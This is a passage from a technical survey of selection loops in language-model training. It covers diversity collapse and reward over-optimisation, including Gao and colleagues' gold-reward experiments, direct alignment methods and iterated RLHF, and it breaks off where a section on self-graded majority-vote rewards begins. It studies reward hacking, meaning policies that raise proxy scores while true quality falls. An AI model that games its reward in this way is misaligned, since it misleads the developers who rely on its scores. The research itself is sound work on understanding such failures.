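E_next[exp(r)] ≥ E_t[exp(r)] + ((K − 1)/K) · Var_t[exp(r)] / exp(r_max)

Here r_max is the highest reward the starting model can achieve. The factor (K − 1)/K is one half when users choose between two outputs and approaches 1 as the number of candidates grows. If all the outputs have the same reward, the variance is zero and selection changes nothing.

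Since the average of exp(r) cannot exceed exp(r_max), the total gain over all rounds is limited. The variances must therefore have a finite sum, so the variance must shrink towards zero. The loop raises the average reward by removing the differences in reward that selection depends on.

Ferbach and colleagues also found that if the starting model gives positive probability to outputs with the maximum reward, the policy converges to the starting distribution restricted to those outputs. Those outputs keep their original relative proportions. In their idealised loop, selection can't create an output that the starting model could never produce.

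The theorem concerns only variation in reward. A thousand different outputs that all receive the maximum reward have no variance in reward, and all of them survive. How much variety remains therefore depends on how often the scorer gives ties. A pass/fail verifier gives every correct answer the same score, but a reward model usually gives even two similar texts slightly different scores, so only one text may have the highest. The theorem also assumes a single fixed reward. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, proved that alternating at random between two rewards can preserve a mixture.

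Biologists will recognise the formula for the gain. According to Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, selection raises mean fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Here exp(r) plays the part of fitness. The Price equation, named after George Price, extends the idea to any trait. If the model reproduces the winners exactly, the change in the average true objective V over one round is

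E_next[V] − E_t[V] = Cov_t(exp(r), V) / E_t[exp(r)]

The true objective therefore rises in rounds where the covariance of exp(r) and V is positive, and falls where it is negative. This covariance is taken over the current policy's outputs, so a correlation that developers measured on the starting model can become out of date.

The parallel between natural selection and learning has a long literature. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) describes natural selection as an algorithm for accumulating information. It notes formal links to Bayesian updating and machine learning, but calls a deeper unification an open problem. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) develops the comparison with learning algorithms further.

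### An example with three outputs

Suppose a model answers a prompt with A 50% of the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. A and B each have a true value of 1, and the scorer rates them correctly. C has a true value of 0.5, but the scorer gives it 1.2. Each round multiplies the odds of C against the other two by exp(0.2), or about 1.22.

| Rounds | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
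|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 1.040 | 0.900 |
| 5 | 37.2% | 22.3% | 40.5% | 1.081 | 0.798 |
| 10 | 22.0% | 13.2% | 64.9% | 1.130 | 0.676 |
| 20 | 4.3% | 2.6% | 93.2% | 1.186 | 0.534 |
| 30 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 99.0% | 1.198 | 0.505 |

The proxy reward rises in every round while the true value falls. One round does little harm, since C's share rises only from 20% to 23%, but the harm builds up as each round repeats the same error. If C were really worth 1.2, the policy would lose A and B just as quickly, but the true value would rise towards 1.2.

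The variance of the reward grows until about round seven, when C makes up half the outputs, and then shrinks. A developer watching the proxy reward would see progress speed up and then slow down, so accelerating progress doesn't show that the loop still has plenty of variation left.

In theory, a better scorer could reverse the loss of variation. If it gave C its true value of 0.5 from round 30 onwards, the original proportions would return after 12 more rounds, because the shares of A and B never quite reach zero. But a real loop works with finite samples. At round 30, a batch of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of containing neither A nor B, and selection cannot favour an output that isn't in the batch.

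### What real data does to the loop

Developers rarely train only on selected model outputs. Ferbach and colleagues therefore also analysed a loop in which each new model trains on a mix of reference data and winners, with λ winners for each reference example. The reference data can be real data or outputs from the starting model.

When reference data is mixed in, it makes up a share 1/(1 + λ) of the training set, so no output can fall below that fraction of its original probability. In a half-and-half mixture, A always keeps at least 25% and B at least 15%. With many candidates per round, C settles at about 24%, and the average true value stays at about 0.88 however long the loop runs. A larger scoring error would do more damage, but it could not push A or B below these minimums.

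Ferbach and colleagues proved that even when reference data is mixed in, the average of exp(r) still ends up higher than under the reference data alone. They also proved that if λ is less than 1/(K − 1), the policy's KL divergence from the reference distribution never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). When users choose among four pictures, this guarantee applies only if the winners make up less than a quarter of the training data. If they make up one sixth, the KL divergence is at most about 0.92 nats.

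One test of the theory used an image generator trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 pictures, and a simulated user kept 2,500 of them. A separate image classifier with 92.4% accuracy supplied the reward.

When Ferbach and colleagues used a classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane as the reward, the generator produced almost only airplanes within ten rounds. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This reward does not specify a class, but the class proportions still grew more and more uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When real photographs made up two thirds of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly even, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

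The confidence experiment is more worrying for designers of real loops, because a scorer can favour one kind of output without anyone intending it, and repetition turns a small preference into a large imbalance. The experiment used small pictures and few rounds, but its real neural network could not reproduce the winners exactly, so the prediction does not depend entirely on the assumption of exact reproduction.

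### The optimum itself can be narrow

Since the loop and KL-regularised training lead to the same formula, ordinary RLHF may have a narrow end point too. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examined the best possible policy under the usual objective, leaving aside how training gets there. For any two outputs, the formula for π\* gives

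log[π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

Suppose the reference model gives two answers the same probability, their rewards differ by 0.1, and β is 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common. At the optimum, the higher-scoring answer is exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. The gap of 0.1 might reflect only a turn of phrase that the reward model scores highly. More computing power or a better optimiser would only bring the policy closer to this optimum.

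Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the variety of the original model. Without it, they point out, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Their view is compatible with the account above, because the protection depends on β. In the three-output example, β = 1 gives C a probability of 23%, while β = 0.001 gives it nearly 100%. However, the result for β = 0.001 is where training would eventually end, after the equivalent of 1,000 rounds of the idealised loop, and a real training run may stop long before then.

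When two outputs have the same reward, the last term of the formula is zero, so the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity too, because they call a policy diverse only if every high-reward output has a high probability. The policy has failed to broaden, but no correct output has to become rarer. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by one method 15% of the time, by another 1% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. With a pass/fail verifier and a very small β, the optimum uses the first method 94% of the time and the second 6%. The second method is still only one-fifteenth as common as the first, but six times as common as before.

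If one output has a higher reward and the other a higher reference probability, β determines which one dominates. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, a familiar output had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one had a reward of 1. The policy gave more probability to the familiar output when β was above about 0.13 and to the rarer one when β was lower. The two are equally likely at only one value of β. Some researchers had hoped that reversing the direction of the KL penalty would preserve more variety. This gives a different formula for the optimum, but GX-Chen and colleagues found that this optimum can also be narrow.

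### Why equally good outputs disappear too

Exact retraining and the KL-regularised optimum both keep the ratio of A to B at five to three. Real training often reduces variety among correct answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports fewer distinct kinds of solution after RLVR in 14 of 15 comparisons on one model. The exact formulas must therefore leave out something important.

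Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that if correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the expected reward is the total probability of the correct answers. A policy that always gives the same correct answer therefore has an expected reward of 1, and so does one that spreads its probability evenly over a hundred correct answers. Since the reward doesn't favour either policy, the outcome depends on the details of training. Theorists have proposed several ways those details could reduce diversity.

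**Drift.** Chance alone can remove outputs, as it did with the two geometry proofs. If each new model reproduces the ten kept proofs exactly, the probability that two randomly chosen proofs use different methods falls by a tenth per round on average, from 50% at the start to 17% after ten rounds and 6% after twenty. With 1,000 proofs per round, the loss would be a hundred times slower. This is the Wright–Fisher model from population genetics, in which a method's chance of being the last one left equals its current share.

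Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, combine this noise with the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe competition between types:

dp_i/dt = p_i · (φ_i − φ_avg)

Here φ_i is the score that a training method effectively gives to output i, and φ_avg is the policy's average score. The log of the ratio between two outputs changes at the rate φ_i − φ_j, so the fate of two correct answers depends on whether their scores differ. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar predict a different outcome for each of three methods:

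- In STaR, the filtered fine-tuning method, a correct answer's score rises with its share of the correct answers. The most common one pulls ahead and eventually takes over.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group average. All correct answers get the same score, so nothing pushes their ratio either way.
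- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. An answer's score falls as it becomes more common, which pushes the preferred answers towards equal probabilities.

Sampling adds random changes with variance p_i(1 − p_i)/B, where B is the batch size. Under GRPO, the scores do not reverse these changes, so the policy drifts until only one or a few correct answers remain. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar simulated a policy with twelve possible outputs, eight of them correct. STaR collapsed almost immediately. With GRPO, one output took over after a median of about 4,700 steps at a batch size of 16, but no output had taken over by step 5,000 at a batch size of 64. This fits the theory, in which the time needed is proportional to the batch size, so a batch size of 64 would need around 19,000 steps.

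**Feedback from gradient steps.** Training adjusts a model's parameters, and this can favour common outputs even without sampling noise. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, give each output its own adjustable number, or logit, and convert the logits into probabilities with the usual softmax formula. Changing an output's logit affects the expected reward by p_i·a_i, where a_i is the output's advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward. If training follows this slope,

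d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

Two correct answers have the same advantage a, so the right-hand side becomes (p_i − p_j)·a. The advantage is positive as long as the policy still gives some wrong answers, so the more common of the two becomes even more likely relative to the other.

The effect can be large. Suppose a policy gives correct answer A 25% of the time, correct answer B 15% of the time, and a single wrong answer the remaining 60%. If training follows the equation until accuracy reaches 99%, A becomes 7.6 times as common as B, up from 1.7 times at the start. At 99.9% accuracy, A is about 22 times as common as B, whose probability has dropped from 15% to about 4%. Exact retraining would have raised B to 37.5%.

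*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a model that mixes several fixed policies. When two of the policies are equally good and better than some of the others, the ratio of the initially larger weight to the smaller one keeps growing.

Lochab and colleagues found the same feedback in GRPO and added a second stage. If training samples K answers per prompt, an answer with a probability far below 1/K rarely appears. For example, an answer with 1% probability is missing from 85% of groups of 16 samples, and its probability falls whenever training reinforces other answers. Such an answer will still appear occasionally, so their conclusion that it cannot recover is slightly too strong. In their small simulation, the correct answer with the highest initial probability ended up with nearly all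 the probability. When all the correct answers started out equally likely, an arbitrary one came to dominate.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) applies a similar analysis to whole strategies, for GRPO and two related algorithms, GSPO and DAPO. It finds that small differences in advantage between strategies grow until one dominates, and that this happens faster than any change in the mix of solutions within a strategy. A model could therefore settle on one strategy while still expressing it in many ways, and a measure of diversity based on wording would not detect the loss.

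In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) consider a model that draws one set of samples and then trains to the KL-regularised optimum. Correct answers in the set receive a reward of 1. Everything else receives 0, including correct answers that were not sampled. Common correct answers are more likely to be sampled, so they are more likely to gain probability. Gai and colleagues call this selection bias.

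With 100 samples, the chance of missing an answer is 37% if its probability is 1%, and about 1 in 38,000 if its probability is 10%. In this model, if β is 0.1, missing an answer makes it about 22,000 times rarer relative to a correct answer that was found. A miss does less harm when training keeps drawing fresh samples, because a later batch may include the missing answer.

Gai and colleagues describe a second effect, reinforcement bias. When the sample contains every correct answer, each one gains probability in proportion to what it had before. They argue that this sharpens the policy further, but it multiplies the probabilities of all the correct answers by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. In their model, those ratios can change only when the sample misses a correct answer.

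### Where the idealisations disagree

These analyses make different predictions about two correct answers with equal rewards, mainly because they simplify training in different ways.

| Idealisation | Ratio between two equally rewarded outputs | Effect of larger samples |
|---|---|---|
| Exact retraining on winners (Ferbach and colleagues) | Stays the same | None, as the sample is already unlimited |
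| Optimum with a KL penalty (GX-Chen and colleagues) | Same as in the reference model | None, as the analysis has no sampling |
| Replicator equation with noise, for GRPO (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar) | Changes at random until one output takes over | Slow the loss |
| Gradient steps on separate logits (Sinha and colleagues) | Moves in favour of the more common output | Do not remove the feedback |
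| One sample, then exact optimisation (Gai and colleagues) | Changes only if the sample misses one of them | Make the loss less likely |

The sharpest conflict concerns STaR and GRPO. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar predict rapid collapse for STaR and slow drift for GRPO, but they define STaR's score directly instead of deriving it from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning reproduced the distribution of filtered answers exactly, it would multiply the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, leaving their ratios unchanged. A single gradient step on separate logits does produce their score for STaR. But Lochab and colleagues found that the same kind of step also favours the more common answer under GRPO. Much of the predicted difference therefore comes from modelling the two methods differently, and it would be unwise to choose GRPO over STaR based on this theorem.

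Their prediction for DPO also depends on the simplification of comparing every output's probability with one common reference level. If the score compared each output's probability with its own probability in the reference model, it would push the policy towards the reference model's ratios, which may be far from equal.

Sinha and colleagues go too far when they call collapse inevitable even with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. Their equation describes training on expected reward alone. With a KL penalty, the probabilities of equally rewarded outputs have their original ratio at the optimum, so the penalty must eventually reverse the feedback. If β is very small, though, this reversal could take longer than any real training run, and their equation may still describe the training that developers see.

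They also write that the initial values of p·a determine which output wins, but this is true only early in training. Suppose A has a 30% probability and a reward of 1, C has a 10% probability and a reward of 1.2, and all other outputs have a reward of 0. At first, p·a is 0.17 for A and 0.08 for C, so A's lead grows. But Barzdukas and colleagues proved that, under exact gradient ascent, every output with less than the maximum reward eventually disappears, so C wins in the end. If the run stopped early, the worse output would be the more probable one, even though the scorer ranked the two correctly.

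All of these models treat outputs, or groups of outputs, as separate items. A real language model uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one coordinate proof may make other coordinate proofs more likely, including some that were not in any training batch. Shared weights could protect rare solutions or help a common method spread, and none of the theorems establishes which effect is stronger.

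Repeating training from the same starting model could help distinguish the explanations. If drift is the main cause, different methods should survive in different runs, each in a share of runs about equal to its initial share, and larger batches should slow the loss of diversity. If gradient feedback is the main cause, the initially most common method should win nearly every time, and larger batches should make little difference.

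## Experiments in which the true objective is known

Researchers cannot determine from theory alone when selecting on a real reward model starts to lower the true objective. They can find out by experiment, using a gold reward model in place of the true objective.

### The gold-reward design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton set out the design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their usual policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations to follow instructions. It generated pairs of answers to a wide range of prompts, and a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters scored each pair and labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers collected 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised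 the policy against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with that proxy and the gold model.

Reward scores have no natural zero, so they shifted each model's scores to give the starting policy an average of 0. They also divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. A gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

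One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a passage about a tornado full of sharp debris, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores on a single prompt vary irregularly with n, and a regular curve appears only in the average over many prompts.

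### The fitted curves

On average, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas described the gold score R in terms of d, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from where it started:

- Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The researchers fitted a and b separately for each method and each proxy. Roughly, a measures how much the policy gains per unit of distance at the start, and b measures how quickly that gain shrinks as the distance grows.

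For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2b·d, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). It returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples per prompt. The score falls to 0.66 with 60,000 samples and reaches zero with about 24 million. It falls slowly as n increases because the KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n.

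For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is a − b − b·log d. The score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b·d. It returns to zero at 2.7 times this value of d, or 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where it gives an infinite slope.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. This is a problem in practice because developers can see the proxy score but not the true score.

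The same rise and fall occurs when models are trained against rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an answer should meet, instead of reward models that learn a single number from comparisons. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score on medical questions unlike those in training peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

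### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and allowed more optimisation before those scores declined. Under reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every proxy size, and b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Small changes in b have a large effect on the peak because b appears inside an exponential in its formula. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from about 7 nats to 20 and raises the gold score there from 1.36 to 1.79.

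Training on more comparisons also helped, although Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

A policy with six billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and later work complicates this finding.

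In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter language model trained to predict which of two stories Reddit users had voted higher. Smaller language models learned from its labels to judge stories, then supplied the preferences used to train the policies. When these judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of a run of about 460 steps. A four-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and an eight-billion-parameter one around step 130.

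These results need not contradict the earlier ones, because Gao and colleagues measured where the peak fell in KL divergence, while Raychev and colleagues measured it in training steps. But these results do suggest that a large policy can over-optimise within a number of steps that is safe for a small one.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty, the usual protection against over-optimisation, raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. It made the policy settle closer to the reference model, much as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings. A stronger pull towards the reference model can also keep the policy from reaching its peak gold score. When Raychev and colleagues weakened that pull by cutting its coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002, the policy's best gold rating rose from 357 to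 1,122.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement, and also to do the same damage. Some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting the gold or proxy score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

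### Training without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether direct preference optimisation (DPO) over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They also tested IPO and SLiC, two related methods with different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, at seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy near the reference model. GPT-4 judged how often each policy's summaries beat the ones in the dataset.

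Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, for all three methods. With loose constraints, most policies did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The decline began before training had gone through the dataset once, so memorising repeated examples can't explain it.

Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted their win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. Their results therefore support the hump shape but don't show which formula is right.

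These methods still use a proxy reward, though they don't train it separately. DPO in effect treats β·log(π/π_ref) as the reward, where β sets the strength of the constraint, so the policy is also its own reward model. The comparisons leave much of this implied reward undetermined. Suppose the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one preferring answer A to B and the other B to A, and don't include answer C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the policy does the same. A policy that gives them 50% each therefore fits the data no better than one that gives them 1% each and C the remaining 98%. In a small simulated task, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the data.

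The smallest model began to deteriorate almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. Enlarging the policy in DPO also enlarges the implied reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models over-optimised less, so this result need not contradict their finding about policy size.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compared training on a fixed dataset with training on fresh samples from the policy. It used a gold preference model and four datasets. Under both approaches, performance rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, but training on fresh samples reached a higher peak on every dataset.

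Decline in the true objective is common in these experiments, but its timing varies a great deal with the proxy. In the best IPO runs it had barely begun, if at all, when training ended. The experiments therefore don't support the stronger claim, made in a survey by Wang and colleagues, that eventual decline is "a structural guarantee" of optimising a simplified objective.

### Accuracy is a poor guide to robustness

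If decline depends on the proxy, developers need a way to tell good proxies from bad ones before training against them. The obvious test is accuracy on comparisons the proxy has not seen. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, and found weak evidence for this.

Later results are less encouraging. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between the accuracy of the implied reward and the quality of the policy. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often than verdict-only judges at every size, but policies trained against the verdict-only judges peaked higher in seven of eight matched comparisons. Their average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two thirds of head-to-head comparisons.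 They also lost less between the peak and the end of training, 60 points compared with 130.

The same thing happened within a single reasoning judge's training. The version from step 250 trained a better policy than the version from step 300, although it was less accurate (79.2% versus 82.3%).

A likely reason is that the accuracy tests used stories written by people, whereas the judges had to guide a policy whose stories grew steadily less like human ones. Raychev and colleagues do not attribute the result to the reasoning itself, because they also trained the two types of judge by different methods.

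### Adding the amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of preference data, but *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one. It starts from a simple model of selection in which each possible response has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and only a fraction p of responses are relevant to a given prompt. A dataset of M comparisons includes at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and it contains no information about the rest.

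Even someone who made perfect use of the labels could do no better than to choose the best of those 2pM responses. The best of m normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log m). Separately, a policy that stays within K nats of the reference model can gain at most σ√(2K). Both limits apply, so

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

They also prove that a developer can come close to this limit. The developer picks √(2M) responses and uses the M comparisons to compare every pair, which gives their full ranking. Choosing the highest-ranked relevant response then comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit when K and M are large.

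The formula implies steeply diminishing returns to data. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises √(log M) by only 40%. The formula also suggests how far to optimise. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM), which allows about 2.3 more nats for every tenfold increase in data. Their own construction can use only half that, and p is hard to estimate, so the recommendation gives a growth rate for K but no usable value.

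To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A fixed language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled 300 pairs per prompt. For evaluation, the same language model wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers recorded the highest average gold score for each proxy at any n up to 8,192, and looked at how this peak grew with M.

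A straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were free of noise and about 95% to 96% when random noise reversed a third of them. Lines in M or √M fitted much worse. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker. For the smallest proxy, the two explained 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation respectively, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. The advantage of √(log M) was statistically clear only for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels.

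The new law revises the old one by tying the height of the peak to the amount of data, but it does not explain why the gold score falls afterwards. In the theory, the proxy's score for a response is the best possible estimate of its gold reward given the labels. For such a proxy, the expected gold score always equals the expected proxy score, so optimising past the limit would neither raise nor lower the gold score. The fall must come from real proxies making less good use of their labels than this ideal proxy does. Aouad and colleagues also trained no policies. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool, which is a milder test than letting a policy change what it writes.

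### Refreshing the proxy between rounds

All of these experiments used one proxy, or one fixed set of judgements, from start to finish. Iterated RLHF instead refreshes the reward model in every round. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal stretches, each with a new proxy. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, each stretch contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)). The total is

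R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

Refreshing the proxy over k rounds therefore adds b·d·log k to the gold score. At the distance where a single run would peak, the gold score is b·d, so two rounds would raise it by 69% and four by 139%. The paper did not test the assumptions behind this calculation.

Wolf and colleagues ran the experiment with a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter proxies and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the gold model chose the better answer of each pair. The researchers then trained a new proxy, optimised a policy against it for 6,000 steps, and measured the proxy and gold scores on 2,000 unseen instructions. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds. They mainly studied what each round should inherit from earlier ones.

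| What the round inherits | Options compared | Result by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | The latest round's data only; a sample from all rounds, with the total held constant; everything collected so far | Keeping everything gave the highest gold scores, chiefly between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward model | The latest only; the mean or the minimum of all the proxies' scores; one model with averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters; at 160 million, the mean and the minimum came close to keeping all the data |
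| Starting policy | The reference model; the previous round's policy; a blend of the previous round's starting and final weights | Restarting from the reference model was the most robust |

Over-optimisation shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth, policies that restarted from the reference model kept a positive gold score at those distances, regardless of the proxy's training data. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Progress then slowed, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round in every configuration. The averages also slightly overstate how good the later proxies were. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, they found that the two still grew further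 apart at high KL divergence.

Extra data can explain only part of this. By the fourth round, a proxy trained on all the comparisons so far had four times as many as in the first, but a proxy trained on only the latest 1,000 also prevented the collapse. It must also have helped that the comparisons came from a policy that had already been optimised. Still, the first round was easy to improve on, because its proxy had only 1,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues' reward models barely beat chance with fewer than 2,000.

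The choice of starting policy had the most effect on whether training succeeded. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, using sampled data, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, which left later rounds with little variation to work with. Blending the weights gave steadier progress, but the worst-affected runs still did not recover. Restarting avoids the problem because only the improved proxy carries over from earlier rounds. However, each round then has to repeat earlier progress, and Wolf and colleagues think that blending might catch up given more rounds or larger reward models.

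Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that every round starts where the last one stopped. Of the configurations Wolf and colleagues tested, the one closest to this assumption did worst. Their experiment confirms that fresh labels help, but it does not support the size of the gain that the formula predicts.

### Why these rounds helped when theory predicts harm

In the three-output example above, every round made the policy worse because the fixed scorer kept overrating answer C. In Wolf and colleagues' first round, longer optimisation against one proxy also eventually lowered the gold score. Later rounds did better because the proxy changed.

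The same example shows how a new proxy helps. After ten rounds with the fixed scorer, C makes up 65% of the outputs. If the gold model then labels 1,000 random pairs, about 456 of them will set C against A or B, and C will lose every time. A reward model fitted to those labels would rank C last, and selecting with it would begin to reduce C's share. The new labels can correct the old proxy's error because over-optimisation has filled the new data with the outputs that the old proxy overrated.

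After 30 rounds, however, C makes up 99% of the outputs, and only about 20 of the 1,000 pairs would include an alternative. A reward model trained at that point would have little evidence against C, and if training continued from the current policy, A and B would rarely appear and so would rarely be rewarded. This may explain why Wolf and colleagues' over-optimised policies were so hard to recover. Diversity loss is a separate failure from over-optimisation, but here it makes over-optimisation harder to repair. Restarting from the reference model returns A and B to their original frequencies, and keeping the old comparisons preserves evidence from when they were common.

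Theory and experiment therefore agree when the source of the scores is taken into account. Repeated optimisation against a fixed proxy compounds the proxy's errors, but new labels from the true objective in each round can remove them. This correction requires outside judgement in every round, which is missing from a loop that takes its proxy from the model itself.

### What a gold score leaves out

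In these experiments the labels are right by definition, because the gold model is the true objective. Human raters, however, can prefer an answer that only looks good. Gao and colleagues describe this gap between the labels and what people actually want as a further source of over-optimisation, and the main limitation of the experiments is that they cannot capture it. This limitation particularly affects the encouraging results on iterated RLHF. If raters share a blind spot, fresh ratings will reproduce it in every round, and each new proxy will learn it.

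The gold model and the proxies may also resemble each other more than either resembles a person. Gao and colleagues built both from GPT-3 models and acknowledge that correlation between reward models could prevent the results from carrying over to real settings. Raychev and colleagues used one model family throughout, and their gold model, like their more successful judges, gave verdicts without reasoning. When they asked a different, larger model from the same family to compare the best stories from each side, it preferred those from the verdict-only judges' policies in 42 of 80 cases (52.5%). The 95% interval of 42% to 63% includes 50%, so this result doesn't confirm the gold model's ranking. Rafailov and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training on human preferences and grading with GPT-4, but some of the fall in win rate could then reflect disagreement between GPT-4 and the human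 labellers.

Few of these studies measured diversity. Gao and colleagues report scores and KL divergence, neither of which measures how many kinds of answer a policy can still give, and Aouad and colleagues trained no policy that could have lost diversity. Raychev and colleagues examined their stories and found that when one policy trained with a verdict-only judge reached its peak gold rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line. The gold model compares only two stories at a time, so its ratings could not reflect this repetition across the whole set.

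## Loops that grade themselves

Unlike the loop in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, a self-graded loop has no outside labels to correct its proxy. The most studied version samples several answers to each problem, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards every answer that matches it. Because the policy's own answers determine the reward, each update to the policy also changes the proxy. The policy can therefore receive more reward without becoming more accurate if its answers agree more often.

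Grading answers by counting them is attractive because it needs no answer key. It also adds almost no computation, since reinforcement learning already samples dozens of answers per problem.

### Why a constant answer earns full reward

Suppose the policy gives answer a to problem x with probability p(a | x). With enough samples, the vote picks the most probable answer, so the expected reward is

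max_a p(a | x)

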